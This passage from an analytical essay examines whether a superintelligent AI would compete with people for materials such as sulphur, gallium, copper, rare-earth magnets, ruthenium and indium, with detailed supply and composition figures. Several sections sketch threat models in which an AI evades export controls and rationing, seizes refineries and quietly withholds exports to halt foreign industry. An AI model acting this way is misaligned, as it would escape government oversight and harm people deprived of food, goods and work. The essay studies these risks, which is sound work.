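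Sulphur had the widest effects. The region supplies about a quarter of the world's sulphur, and half of all seaborne sulphur passes through the strait. Factories turn it into sulphuric acid, which mining companies and refiners need to process copper, nickel, cobalt, lithium and rare earths. Fertiliser makers need the same acid. In May 2026 China limited its exports of sulphuric acid to protect supplies at home, and the price surged elsewhere. For some producers of critical minerals, acid became a bigger expense than energy.

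The disruption thus spread from a sea lane to oil and gas by-products, then to an acid, and then to several metals and fertiliser. A government with no part in the war made the shortage worse for other countries by protecting its own industries. All this could happen without anyone wanting another country's copper. It would be hard to tell from a list of the elements in a chip that its price or supply could depend on sulphur.

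The sulphur shortage also suggests a way an AI could harm people that the earlier arguments about mines and warehouses leave out. A superintelligence that opened many new mines quickly would need a great deal of sulphuric acid to process the ore. Farmers could then face a fertiliser shortage even if the AI never touched their land or took any metal they were using.

### How AI buyers can squeeze everyone else

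A buyer can deprive others of a material just by paying more for it. How much more it can afford to pay depends on how large a part of its costs the material makes up. Akimitsu calls this share θ. If the price of the material rises to *k* times its old level and nothing else changes, the cost of the finished product rises by

(k − 1) × θ

The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. With *k* at 3, θ is about 0.05%. A car that costs $40,000 to make would contain about $20 worth of rare earths, and tripling their price would add $40, which a carmaker would hardly notice. But rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet, so the same increase would raise a magnet maker's costs by 80%. A magnet maker that had agreed to sell at a fixed price could easily go bankrupt while its customers did well.

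The materials in a chip cost very little compared with its design and manufacture. Akimitsu concludes that a chipmaker has much more to fear from losing a material altogether than from paying more for it. Because the materials are such a small part of the cost, chipmakers can also outbid many other users, though Akimitsu does not draw that conclusion. Suppose an AI server that sells for $300,000 contains $10 worth of some metal, and a lamp that sells for $10 contains $1 worth. If the metal's price rises twentyfold, the server costs another $190, an increase of less than 0.1%. The lamp costs another $19, and hardly anyone will buy it for $29. The server maker gets the metal and the lamp maker goes out of business, even though neither wished the other harm.

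The AI industry can easily afford these materials. At May 2026 prices, ten tonnes of dysprosium oxide cost about $14.5 million, less than a thousandth of the price of one advanced chip factory. But carmakers can afford expensive dysprosium too, as the IEA's example shows. When two industries can both easily afford a material, its price can rise very far before either buys less, as happened with yttrium. Who gets the metal may then depend on long-term contracts, or on a licence that only one of them has.

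AI companies' purchases have already left other buyers short of memory chips. An AI accelerator has stacks of very fast memory beside it, and Akimitsu reports that only three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They also make much of the ordinary memory in phones and computers. Factory space used for one kind is unavailable for the other, and new factories take years to build. As AI companies bought more memory in 2026, the ordinary kind became scarce, and phones and PCs became more expensive to make.

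The makers of cheap phones are the most exposed to rising memory prices, because memory makes up a larger share of their phones' cost and they have less room to absorb the increase. Some customers will pay the higher price, and others will have to keep an old phone or go without. The poorest customers are likely to lose the most, though no AI company set out to take anything from them.

The memory shortage is only a partial guide to what would happen with a metal. Memory is a manufactured product and, more importantly, AI buys enough of the supply to leave phone makers short. Van de Graaf cites a forecast that data centres will account for only about 2% of world copper demand in 2030, too little to crowd out many other users, but over a tenth of gallium demand. Copper also makes up 10–15% of the price of a transformer or power cable, so a higher copper price would raise costs for the manufacturers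 of that equipment. On present forecasts, AI is likely to squeeze other buyers of a few minor metals long before it squeezes other buyers of copper.

Electricity and water show how governments may respond when AI buyers strain domestic supplies. Van de Graaf reports that data centres use about a quarter of the power in Virginia, which makes it harder for utilities to serve other customers. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator froze new projects, except those that could generate their own power. The data centres' owners could have paid more, but that alone would no longer have secured them a connection.

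### What would be different with a superintelligence

Outbidding would work much the same way for a superintelligence. It requires only a rich buyer, a material whose supply grows slowly, and sellers who accept the highest offer. A more capable AI would make each chip more valuable, so the chips' owners could afford to pay more for the metal in them. AI's demand would also grow as a share of the supply. If AI bought a large part of the world's gallium or dysprosium, other users could expect at least as much trouble as phone makers have had in 2026. Gallium supply would be especially hard to expand because the metal is a byproduct of processing other ores and has no mines of its own.

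The physical links between industries would also remain. An AI that used acid to mine copper would still need a supply of acid, and a machine that needs yttrium would stop without it, whether a person or an AI owned it. A superintelligence might find ways around such shortages that people have missed, but until it did, it would compete with people for the same supplies.

Export controls work only as long as governments can enforce them. Today, an AI run by a Chinese company would pay Chinese prices, while the same AI in Texas might pay five times as much for gallium and would sometimes be unable to get yttrium. An AI powerful enough to ignore governments would not need an export licence, so the shortage outside China would largely disappear for it. Chinese factories would then have to compete with it for their own country's metal.

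But the refineries would still be in China, and whoever controlled them would have the power that China's commerce ministry has now. An AI that gained control of a few dozen plants could stop car factories on other continents without attacking them, as the licensing requirement China introduced in April 2025 did within weeks. Withholding exports would also be less conspicuous than taking magnets from warehouses, since buyers often can't tell a deliberate refusal from a bureaucratic delay.

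Governments also protect people from being outbid, as Ireland and Singapore did. They can ration a metal, release a stockpile or reserve part of the supply for hospitals. An AI that could evade export controls could presumably evade these measures too. People who dislike the current disputes might therefore be worse off if governments lost control of the trade.

Human competition for these materials is no evidence that an AI won't compete for them later, and it could bring a conflict with an AI closer. A government that cannot get enough dysprosium has a strong reason to use its best AI to find ore and run refineries, and according to the IEA, venture capital is already moving into AI for exploration and extraction. That work would give AI systems practical control over supplies they can now get only from human sellers. Rivalry also makes each government less willing to slow down and check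 whether its AI is aligned. If two states went to war with an AI on each side, a stock of refined metal that saved one side ten days could be worth seizing, for the reasons Christiano gave about wars between AIs.

The contest is also pushing governments to stockpile metals and pay for refineries outside China, which would leave more metal available if an AI began buying heavily. But those refineries take years to build, as USA Rare Earth's factory illustrates, while a government can hand a task to an AI in an afternoon. If superintelligence arrives within the next few years, the supply of these metals will probably be about as concentrated as it is now, and the governments that control it no more willing to share.

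## What today's AI hardware is made of

AI competes with people for a metal only if its machines contain that metal or if manufacturing them uses it up. The accelerators in today's data centres are mostly copper and contain almost none of the metals in dispute between China and the United States. Those metals matter more in the equipment around the accelerators, in the factories that make chips, and most of all in the motors of robots.

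### Inside an accelerator

The most detailed measurements are of the Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020 that became standard equipment at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Researchers from Bonn University and elsewhere took one apart and published its composition in *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025). *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) uses those measurements to estimate how much metal it takes to train an AI model.

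The researchers sorted the parts into groups, including the heat sink, the circuit board, the voltage regulators, and the main chip with its memory. They heated the parts to 500°C to drive off the plastic, ground the rest to a powder and dissolved samples in hot acid under pressure. They used three acid treatments, one of them for elements that are hard to detect, such as silicon, tantalum and gallium. They then fed the solutions into a very hot plasma, in which each element glows at its own wavelengths, and calculated how much of each element was present from the brightness of its light.

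They found 32 elements in the card. Copper made up about 91% of its 1.5 kg, far more than iron, tin, silicon or nickel. Nearly all the copper was in the heat sink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip. The elements they measured in the main chip and its memory, where the computing happens, totalled only about 13 grams. Of the card's 13.4 grams of silicon, 9.4 were in the circuit board, presumably as glass fibre. The main chip contained more chromium than silicon, an odd result that needs checking on a second card.

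The list has no rare earths, gallium, germanium, tantalum or tungsten. This doesn't prove that the card contained none, since the analysis left between 2% and 8% of each main component unmeasured, and chips usually have a little tungsten in their wiring. But the amounts are probably tiny. In a recent outlook, the IEA gives some of its highest scores for supply risk to gallium, the magnet rare earths, yttrium, graphite, tungsten, germanium, tellurium and cobalt. Only cobalt appears in the A100 results, at less than two-hundredths of a gram. (The method did not measure carbon, so it could not have found graphite.)

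A hundred million A100s would contain about 137,000 tonnes of copper, which is about half a per cent of the 28 million tonnes that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives for world copper demand in 2025. The cards would also contain about four tonnes of gold and less than two tonnes of cobalt. An AI could therefore build many times more accelerators than it has without taking much metal from other users, at least for the cards themselves.

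### How many chips it takes to train a model

Falk and colleagues estimate how many A100s a company wears out in training one model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). The number of chips used up is therefore

6 × *N* × *D* / (*F* × *T* × *u*)

where *N* is the number of parameters in use at a time, *D* the number of tokens, *F* the chip's top speed in operations per second, *T* its working life in seconds, and *u* the share of that top speed that goes into useful work.

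OpenAI has never published the design of GPT-4, so Falk and colleagues use an outside estimate of 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. An A100 running at top speed could perform 9.8 × 10²¹ operations in a year. Training therefore uses up 1,174 A100s if the chips last three years and average half their top speed, or 8,800 if they last one year and average a fifth of it. Other designs that the researchers consider would need between a thirteenth and twice as many operations.

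These figures are in whole chip lifetimes, so they are much smaller than the number of chips the data centre had running at once. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That is about 13% of a two-year chip lifetime, so the run used up the equivalent of roughly 3,250 chips. With the same lifetime and OpenAI's reported 35% efficiency, the formula gives 2,515, which is reasonably close.

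Falk and colleagues estimate that these chips contain up to seven tonnes of toxic elements. Nearly all of that is copper, which they count as toxic, and the world uses seven tonnes of copper about every eight seconds.

A single chip from 2020 is a limited guide to what AI companies buy now. Newer accelerators have more memory and run hotter, and many have liquid cooling instead of a large heat sink. The estimate also leaves out the metal lost in refining and manufacturing, the equipment around the card, and the use of a model after training. These gaps could make the true amounts much larger, but they are less likely to make the accelerator a major user of rare earths.

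Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle*, extended the work to eight graphics cards for the French environment agency, ADEME. They also analysed the elements in a second version of the A100 and in the newer GH200. Their report continues the same research project and uses the same measurements for the first A100, so it isn't an independent check on that card.

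Its most useful result is that the heat sink causes about 80% of the mineral depletion from making an A100 card, while the main chip causes about 2.5%. These shares are based on a standard index that converts each metal into an equivalent weight of antimony, with scarcer metals counting for more. The chip causes 83% of the greenhouse gas emissions, because chip factories use so much energy. Lees-Perasso and colleagues caution that the databases behind these figures omit the extra processing needed to reach the purity chipmakers require, so the chip's share may be too low.

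People in the industry told the French researchers that AI cards last two to four years, while Heninger's figure was five to seven. If they last three years, an AI would have to replace a third of its cards every year to keep the same number, about twice as many as on Heninger's figure. It could recover much of the copper from the old ones.

### Servers and data centres

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the typical contents of a standard rack server, which weighs about 15.8 kg. More than three-quarters of that weight is iron and its alloys. The table compares the amounts of some other metals in the server with those in an A100 card.

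| Metal | Main use in a server | Grams in a standard server | Grams in an A100 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Chassis, heat sinks | 1,420 | 7 |
| Copper | Wiring, circuit boards, heat sinks | 1,000 | 1,374 |
| Tin | Solder | 60 | 20 |
| Tungsten | Connections inside chips | 10 | Not found |
| Gold | Connectors, circuit boards | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Rare earths | Hard-drive magnets | 0.7–5 | Not found |
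| Tantalum | Capacitors | 0.3 | Not found |

A single accelerator contains more copper than an entire ordinary server, and a machine with eight of them has 11 kg of copper in the cards alone. Manufacturers keep the full contents of AI servers secret, but Schön and colleagues expect these servers to need more copper, aluminium and rare earths than ordinary ones. The chips draw larger currents, so they need thicker copper conductors, and they give off more heat than air can easily remove. Liquid cooling adds copper or aluminium plates and heat exchangers, and the motors in the pumps and fans often contain rare-earth magnets.

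The rest of a data centre needs far more copper than its chips do. *Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 27 to 66 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, and up to 50,000 tonnes for one very large AI site. A megawatt is enough for 2,500 A100s at 400 watts each, and those cards would contain about 3.4 tonnes of copper. Most of the remainder must be in cables, transformers and cooling equipment. Data centres also use large amounts of steel and concrete, battery minerals such as lithium for backup power, and germanium in some of their optical fibre.

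Gallium probably matters most in the power supply. Electricity reaches a data centre at high voltage and is converted several times before it arrives at a chip at around one volt. Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan's electricity usage by 2030* (2025) reports that gallium-based power electronics are substantially more efficient than conventional silicon designs, and *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026) covers the gallium nitride (GaN) converters that engineers are developing for this purpose. Akimitsu classes gallium as a material for chips, and copper and rare earths as materials for powering, building and cooling data centres. The A100 analysis found no gallium in the accelerator, so this classification is right for gallium only if "chips" includes the small ones that handle power and light.

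IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) has the best-known projection of what all this will add up to. The Oregon Group, an investment research firm, quotes its figures for the minerals that new data centres will need in 2030, as a share of the whole world's demand in 2024:

- Copper: about 2%, or 512,000 tonnes
- Silicon: about 2%, or 75,000 tonnes
- Rare earths: about 3%
- Gallium: about 11% (the IEA's own summary says up to 10% of today's supply)

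The IEA does not seem to have updated these figures since April 2025, and they may already be too low. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that data centres used about 500,000 tonnes of copper in 2024, nearly as much as the IEA expects in 2030. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless construction hardly grows in between. But the IEA's main scenario has data centres' electricity use doubling by 2030, and its *Energy demand from AI* has AI servers' use growing by 30% a year.

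A superintelligence might want to build data centres much faster than projected. If the mix of materials stayed the same, construction would have to reach about nine times the projected level before data centres needed as much gallium as the whole world used in 2024. The figure is about 33 times for rare earths and about 50 times for copper and silicon. Unless supply grew, other buyers would run short long before construction reached those levels. At five times the projected level, data centres would take a tenth of the copper but more than half of the gallium.

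### What the chip factory uses up

Some materials are essential for making a chip but never become part of it. Processing a silicon wafer takes more than 1,000 steps and about 300 chemicals, according to Schön and colleagues. The copper, tungsten and other metals that form the wiring stay in the finished chip, while many of the other materials end up as wastewater, exhaust gas or solid waste.

Chipmakers cool wafers with helium because it conducts heat well for a gas and reacts with almost nothing. Any helium the factory doesn't capture escapes into the air.

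High-purity quartz is used at an earlier stage, when manufacturers make the wafers. They slice wafers from large silicon crystals, which they pull slowly out of a pot of molten silicon. The pot is made of quartz, and impurities in it would spoil the melt. Pots usually crack as they cool, so each one tends to last for only one batch. Ordinary quartz is extremely common, but few deposits are pure enough for this use.

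The yttrium oxide coatings inside chipmaking machines slowly wear away, and factories have to replace or recoat the parts. The coatings protect the chamber walls from the plasma of fluorinated gases that cuts fine patterns into a wafer. The gases break down or escape, and cause 80–90% of a chip factory's direct greenhouse gas emissions. EUV machines also turn tin into plasma to make light. This tin is separate from the tin in the chip's solder.

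Factories also rinse wafers with very pure water. One large factory can use 38 million litres a day. TSMC withdrew about 105 billion litres in 2022 and discharged 71 billion litres of wastewater.

Some of the silicon that does go into chips is wasted too. Lees-Perasso and colleagues estimate the losses with a standard formula for the share of chips that have no defects:

*Y* = ((1 − e^(−*AD*)) / *AD*)²

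Here *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. The A100's main processor covers 8.26 cm². With an assumed 0.1 defects per cm², *Y* is about 46%, so fewer than half of the processors on a wafer would be free of defects. Manufacturers make many of the others usable by switching off the faulty parts, but large chips still use more silicon, gas and water than their finished size suggests.

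In a shortage of helium or yttrium, an AI's existing chips would keep running, but it could not add to them, and within a few years it would struggle to replace those that wore out. Salvage would be little help, unlike in a copper shortage, because taking apart every computer in the world would yield plenty of copper, tin and gold but none of the helium or high-purity quartz used in making the chips. The AI would have to find these materials in stockpiles, keep their producers working, or make chips in some other way.

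### Rare earths, magnets and robots

Permanent magnets account for about 95% of the rare earths the world uses, by value, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. A computer needs magnets mainly where something moves, such as the arm of a hard drive, a fan or a pump. Solid-state drives don't need them because they have no moving parts. A robot may need magnets at every joint, since each one moves.

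Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* reports that a humanoid robot typically has more than 40 motors, which together contain 2 to 4 kg of neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets. Another Argus Media article gives 3.5 to 4 kg. Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* finds that published estimates run from 2 to 4.5 kg. They are lowest for robots with high-ratio gears, which let a small motor produce a large force, and highest for designs common in China, which use larger motors and little gearing.

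In his debate with Cotra, Lee wondered how long it would take to build 100 million robots. Their magnets would weigh

100 million × 2 to 4.5 kg = 200,000 to 450,000 tonnes

China produced about 330,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets in 2025, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *2025 NdFeB Market* (2025). China made 94% of the world's sintered magnets in 2024. If it made the same share of all NdFeB magnets in 2025, the world total was about 350,000 tonnes, and the robots would need between 0.6 and 1.3 years of world output.

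This is probably low, because SMM counts magnet blanks, and factories lose some material when they cut the blanks to shape. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that ten billion humanoids would take 186 times the world's yearly magnet production. On that basis, 100 million would take about 1.9 years of production.

Alden also estimates that a robot's magnets would contain 0.57 to 1.3 kg of neodymium and praseodymium, and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium, which helps the magnets withstand heat. That is as much rare earth as in at least 120 standard servers, and perhaps as many as 2,000. Robot makers don't reveal which grade of magnet they use, and one grade higher or lower could change the amount of dysprosium by up to half.

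On his average figures, 100 million robots would need about 92,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium, slightly more than the 87,000 tonnes sold in 2024. They would also need 5,700 tonnes of dysprosium, compared with the equivalent of 4,700 tonnes sold that year. The sales figure includes terbium, with each tonne counted as 2.5 tonnes of dysprosium because it protects magnets 2.5 times as well.

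How much this would reduce the supply for other buyers depends on how quickly the robots were built. If production were spread evenly over ten years, the robots would need 6–13% of the 2025 magnet output each year. But if production doubled every year, about half of the 100 million robots would be built in the last year, and they would need 28–64% of the 2025 output. That would affect carmakers, whose 21 million electric vehicles sold in 2025 contained about 30,000 tonnes of these magnets, less than a tenth of that year's output.

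Robots are nowhere near that scale yet. Participants in the magnet market told Argus Media that factories would make 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and 890,000 in 2030. Making 100,000 humanoids would take at most 450 tonnes of magnets, or about 0.1% of world output.

Fewer than 100 million robots might be enough for an AI to do without most human workers. Cotra imagined millions of robots working alongside a few thousand people. Five million robots would need 10,000 to 22,500 tonnes of magnets, less than electric vehicles already use in a year. An AI could probably buy that amount without much disruption if it found a willing supplier. Serious competition would come later, if it tried to replace human labour throughout the economy with robots like today's or to expand industry far beyond its present size. An AI that stayed in its data centres and relied on human workers would have little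 use for rare earths.

Robot makers could also use fewer rare earths. Alden reports that motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, could probably drive most joints, though they have to be about 30% heavier to produce the same torque. Motors without permanent magnets are less suitable because they draw current whenever a robot holds still. Ferrite works worst in small joints, especially in the hand, where there is little room for a bigger motor. Hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so an AI short of neodymium could save most of its supply for them. Lee thinks hands are also the part of a robot that engineers are furthest from getting right.

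## What future AI hardware might be made of

An AI that ran short of magnets could redesign its robots, and it could also redesign its computers. So far, though, chipmakers have mostly solved problems by adding elements. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the industry now needs over 85% of all non-radioactive elements, including those used only in manufacturing. Thirty years ago it needed far fewer. A superintelligence might keep adding elements, or it might start again with carbon, which is available almost everywhere. Some possible substrates are already on sale, others work only in laboratories, and molecular manufacturing is still theoretical.

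### Silicon with new metals

A silicon chip computes with transistors, which are tiny switches. A voltage on an electrode called the gate either lets current flow through a strip of silicon called the channel or stops it. An insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. By the early 2000s, chipmakers had thinned this layer, then made of silicon dioxide, to a few atoms, and electrons were leaking through. Intel switched to hafnium oxide in 2007, and other makers of advanced chips followed. An electric field acts more strongly through hafnium oxide, so the layer can be thicker and the gate can still control the channel.

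Hafnium is a by-product metal. It occurs with zirconium, and companies separate the two mainly to supply nuclear reactors with hafnium-free zirconium. But a 2-nanometre film of hafnium oxide covering a 300-millimetre wafer contains only about a milligram of hafnium, so a tonne would coat more than 800 million wafers if none were wasted.

*Selecting Alternative Metals for Advanced Interconnects* (Soulié, Sankaran and colleagues, 2024) argues that making circuits smaller now depends mainly on shrinking the wires between transistors. Those wires are mostly copper, in which an electron travels about 39 nanometres between collisions. In a narrower wire it also hits the sides, which adds resistance. In ruthenium an electron travels only about 6.7 nanometres between collisions, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026), so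 narrowing the wire adds less of this resistance.

Copper also seeps into the surrounding insulation unless a barrier 3 to 4 nanometres thick holds it in. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?*, this leaves only 2 to 4 nanometres for copper in a line 10 nanometres wide. Ruthenium conducts better than copper in lines of 17 nanometres or less. Cobalt, molybdenum and iridium have similar advantages, and *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) adds that all four metals might work without a barrier.

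Ruthenium wires work in the laboratory. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec showcases scalable 16nm Ru interconnects* (2025) describes wires that the Belgian research centre imec made with a centre-to-centre spacing of only 16 nanometres. Imec's *The promise of semi-damascene for future interconnects* proposes introducing the centre's new wiring method when chips need a spacing of about 18 nanometres. Semiconductor Engineering expects ruthenium "won't happen soon", because manufacturers change metals only after getting everything they can from the old one. Copper will almost certainly remain in the wider wires.

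If ruthenium does replace copper in the thinnest wires, chipmakers will depend on a very small supply. IPA's *PGM Fact Sheet Ruthenium* (2026), from the platinum industry's trade association, puts mine production at about 30 tonnes in 2025, over 90% of it from South Africa. All ruthenium is mined as a by-product of other metals, mostly platinum and palladium. Demand rose by 7 tonnes between 2019 and 2025, but refined output rose by only about 3. The price rose 53% in 2025, to $690 an ounce, according to Schulte's *Platinum-Group Metals* (2026), a chapter of the USGS survey.

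Chips need very little of it, however. The mass of a metal film is

*m* = *A* × *t* × *ρ*

where *A* is its area, *t* its thickness and *ρ* the metal's density. A ruthenium film 20 nanometres thick across a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 18 milligrams. Suppose factories put three such layers on ten million wafers a year. The films would weigh about half a tonne. If only a tenth of the ruthenium ended up on the wafers and nobody recovered the rest, the factories would use about five tonnes, a sixth of mine production. That would hurt other buyers, but recycling could prevent most of it.

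At $690 an ounce, a year's mine production of ruthenium costs about $670 million, around 3% of the cost of one advanced chip factory, so an AI company could outbid everyone else. IPA expects that some chemical companies could switch to other catalysts if they accepted worse performance, but chlorine producers would find it much harder to replace their ruthenium-coated electrodes. *Selection of Alternative Local Interconnect Metals* (Boakes, Ragnarsson and colleagues, 2024) proposes that engineers consider security of supply when they choose a wiring metal.

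Molybdenum is easier to obtain, and chipmakers are already using it. In February 2025 the American equipment maker Lam Research announced a machine that deposits it almost atom by atom, in place of tungsten. Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research ushers in new era of semiconductor metallisation* reports that this usually improves resistance by more than 50% and needs no barrier layer. Samsung was the first to use molybdenum wiring in flash memory, and SK Hynix planned to follow by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *The Race to 400-Layer NAND* (2026). The change slightly reduces dependence on tungsten. China is the largest producer of both metals, but its share of molybdenum production is much smaller than its share of tungsten production.

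Engineers may eventually replace the silicon channel too. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented transistors with channels only a few atoms thick, made from compounds of molybdenum or tungsten with sulphur or selenium. *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2026) reports that 94% of them worked. That is impressive for an experiment but far too low for a product, since an A100 has about 54 billion transistors and a 6% failure rate would leave more than three billion of them not working. Conventional chips are likely to keep improving for years. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) covers imec's plans for the next twelve years.

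### Computing with light

An optical processor can represent numbers by the brightness of light. A simple one splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and joins the halves again. They reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay, and the light that comes out has the brightness

*I*ₒᵤₜ = *I*ᵢₙ × cos²(φ/2)

where φ is the delay expressed as an angle. At 90° half the light gets through, so the device has multiplied its input by 0.5. A detector that collects several beams adds them up. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding, and light can do both without charging and discharging metal wires.

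In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described a processor that computes with light and ran standard image and language models almost as accurately as an electronic chip. But it had about 50 billion transistors as well as a million optical parts, because light is hard to store and electronics must supply the numbers and read the results. For now, an AI that computed with light would need nearly all the materials in a silicon chip, plus several scarcer elements.

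Optical links are far more mature than optical processors, and large data centres already depend on them to carry data between machines. Silicon can guide and split light but cannot generate it efficiently, so the lasers need another material, usually indium phosphide. LEDinside's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* (2026) describes it as irreplaceable for this purpose.

Refiners recover indium mainly from zinc ore, which contains at most about 100 parts per million of it. *Indium* (Crangle, 2026), another chapter of the USGS survey, reports that they produced 1,100 tonnes in 2025, about 70% of it in China. China restricted exports in February 2025, and by September its monthly shipments of unwrought indium had fallen 72% from a year earlier. *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo) reports that Jim Anderson, who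 runs the American laser maker Coherent, travelled to China with President Trump's delegation in May 2026, partly to complain about delayed licences for indium phosphide.

The shortage is probably more of finished crystals and export licences than of indium itself. A wafer of indium phosphide 15 centimetres across contains about 44 grams of indium, so one per cent of the 2025 indium output would be enough for 250,000 wafers, ignoring waste. Most indium goes into the transparent coatings on screens. Crangle lists several alternatives to these coatings, including carbon nanotubes and silver nanowires, and reports that the world's refineries could produce 1,700 tonnes of indium a year. An AI that needed more lasers might raise the price of screens, but it would hardly deprive people of them.

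Optical links use three other materials in smaller roles. Applying a voltage to a lithium niobate crystal changes how much it bends light, so engineers use it to write data onto a beam very quickly. Devices that do this are sold commercially, and the newest need only a thin film of the crystal. Germanium detects the light at the far end because it absorbs the infrared wavelengths that pass through silicon. Erbium, a rare earth, amplifies signals in long fibres.

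Erbium is cheap for a heavy rare earth. Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* gives the 2025 price of its oxide as $46 a kilogram, compared with $239 for dysprosium. China's suspended October 2025 rules would restrict it. A single data centre has little use for erbium, but an AI spread over several continents would need it for communication between its sites.

### Superconducting logic

A superconductor carries current with no resistance once it is cold enough. To compute with one, engineers build Josephson junctions, in which a very thin barrier separates two pieces of superconductor. Current crosses the barrier freely up to a limit, *I*꜀. Above that limit the junction gives off a tiny voltage pulse of fixed size, and the circuit reads a pulse as 1 and no pulse as 0. Each pulse uses about

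*E* ≈ *I*꜀ × *h* / 2*e*

where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* the charge of an electron. With a limit of 0.1 milliamps this comes to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, far less than a transistor and its wiring use. Much of the saving goes on cooling. At 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, where helium boils, even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat, and real ones need several hundred.

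The usual metal for superconducting circuits is niobium, which superconducts below about 9 degrees above absolute zero and forms good thin films. Engineers have made niobium circuits for decades, but only small ones. In 2020 a team at Yokohama National University demonstrated a simple processor with just over 20,000 junctions. Even if engineers scaled up such machines enormously, Brazil's near-monopoly of niobium would matter little. Eight layers, each 200 nanometres thick, would put about a gram of niobium on a wafer, so a stockpile of ten tonnes could supply ten million wafers.

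Helium, which hospitals and chip factories also need, would be the greater concern. But a superconducting computer reuses its helium, so it needs a large amount at first and then only enough to replace leaks. An AI that built such computers quickly could still cause a serious shortage while filling them.

Some ceramics superconduct at much higher temperatures. The best known contains yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, and works up to about 93 degrees above absolute zero. Liquid nitrogen is cold enough for that, and nitrogen makes up most of the air. The AI would no longer need helium, but it would need yttrium, which is now very expensive outside China, though other rare earths can replace it in the crystal. Companies already sell this ceramic as tape for powerful magnets, but nobody has found a way to make millions of nearly identical junctions from it, so large computers of this kind can't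 yet be built.

### Magnetic and resistive memory

Today's accelerators spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor. A memory cell that did some of the arithmetic itself would avoid this. Suppose each cell stores a number as its conductance *G*, a measure of how easily current passes. If a circuit applies a voltage *V* to each cell in a column, the currents add up on the shared wire:

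*I* = *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + … + *G*ₙ*V*ₙ

The column has done *n* multiplications and added the results in one step.

Magnetic memory stores a bit in two thin layers of a cobalt-iron alloy with an insulator between them. Current passes more easily when both layers are magnetized in the same direction. Films of platinum, ruthenium and tantalum help hold one layer's direction fixed. In resistive memory, a voltage moves oxygen atoms within a film of hafnium or tantalum oxide, which opens or closes a path for current.

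Both are sold as ordinary memory, but using them for arithmetic is still experimental. In 2022 a group of American and Chinese researchers described NeuRRAM, a chip that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. It had three million resistive cells, which is tiny by the standards of current models. A larger version would need more platinum-group metals or tantalum than ordinary memory does, though again in films weighing milligrams per wafer. It might save more metal than it used, because chips that draw less power need fewer cables, transformers and heat sinks.

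A change in magnetic storage could also reduce demand for ruthenium, a scarce metal that most hard disks now contain. IPA expects newer drives, which briefly heat the disk while writing, to need much less of it.

### Carbon transistors

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide. The tube behaves like a metal or a semiconductor depending on how the sheet is rolled, and a semiconducting tube can replace the silicon channel in a transistor. In 2019 a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, and it ran a short program that printed a greeting. In 2024 researchers at Peking University made a small AI processor from 3,000 nanotube transistors. Both work, but an A100 has millions of times as many transistors.

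Purity is the main difficulty with carbon nanotubes. About a third of the tubes in an ordinary batch are metallic, and a transistor with a metallic tube in it won't switch off properly. The MIT team found circuit designs that tolerate one metallic tube in 10,000, where earlier ones allowed about one in 100 million. A carbon chip could also have as narrow a supply chain as a silicon one. Silicon is abundant, yet Roussilhe and colleagues count only 35 factories in the world that can make the single-crystal wafers chips need.

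Many of these carbon transistors have palladium contacts, some have contacts of scandium or yttrium, which are rare earths, and most sit on silicon wafers. Carbon is also still a poor substitute for copper in power cables, since the best nanotube fibres conduct about a fifth as well as copper wire of the same thickness. An AI that changed only its transistors to carbon would still need almost as much metal as before.

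### Molecular manufacturing and engineered biology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a much more thorough change, molecular manufacturing, in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would build objects by pressing reactive molecules into exact positions. Most of the parts would be diamond-like carbon. The machines could compute without electronics, by sliding rods whose knobs block or release one another, and turn their shafts with electrostatic motors, which have no magnets. *Nanosystems* sketches a factory weighing about a kilogram that would produce its own weight in goods every hour from simple carbon-rich chemicals.

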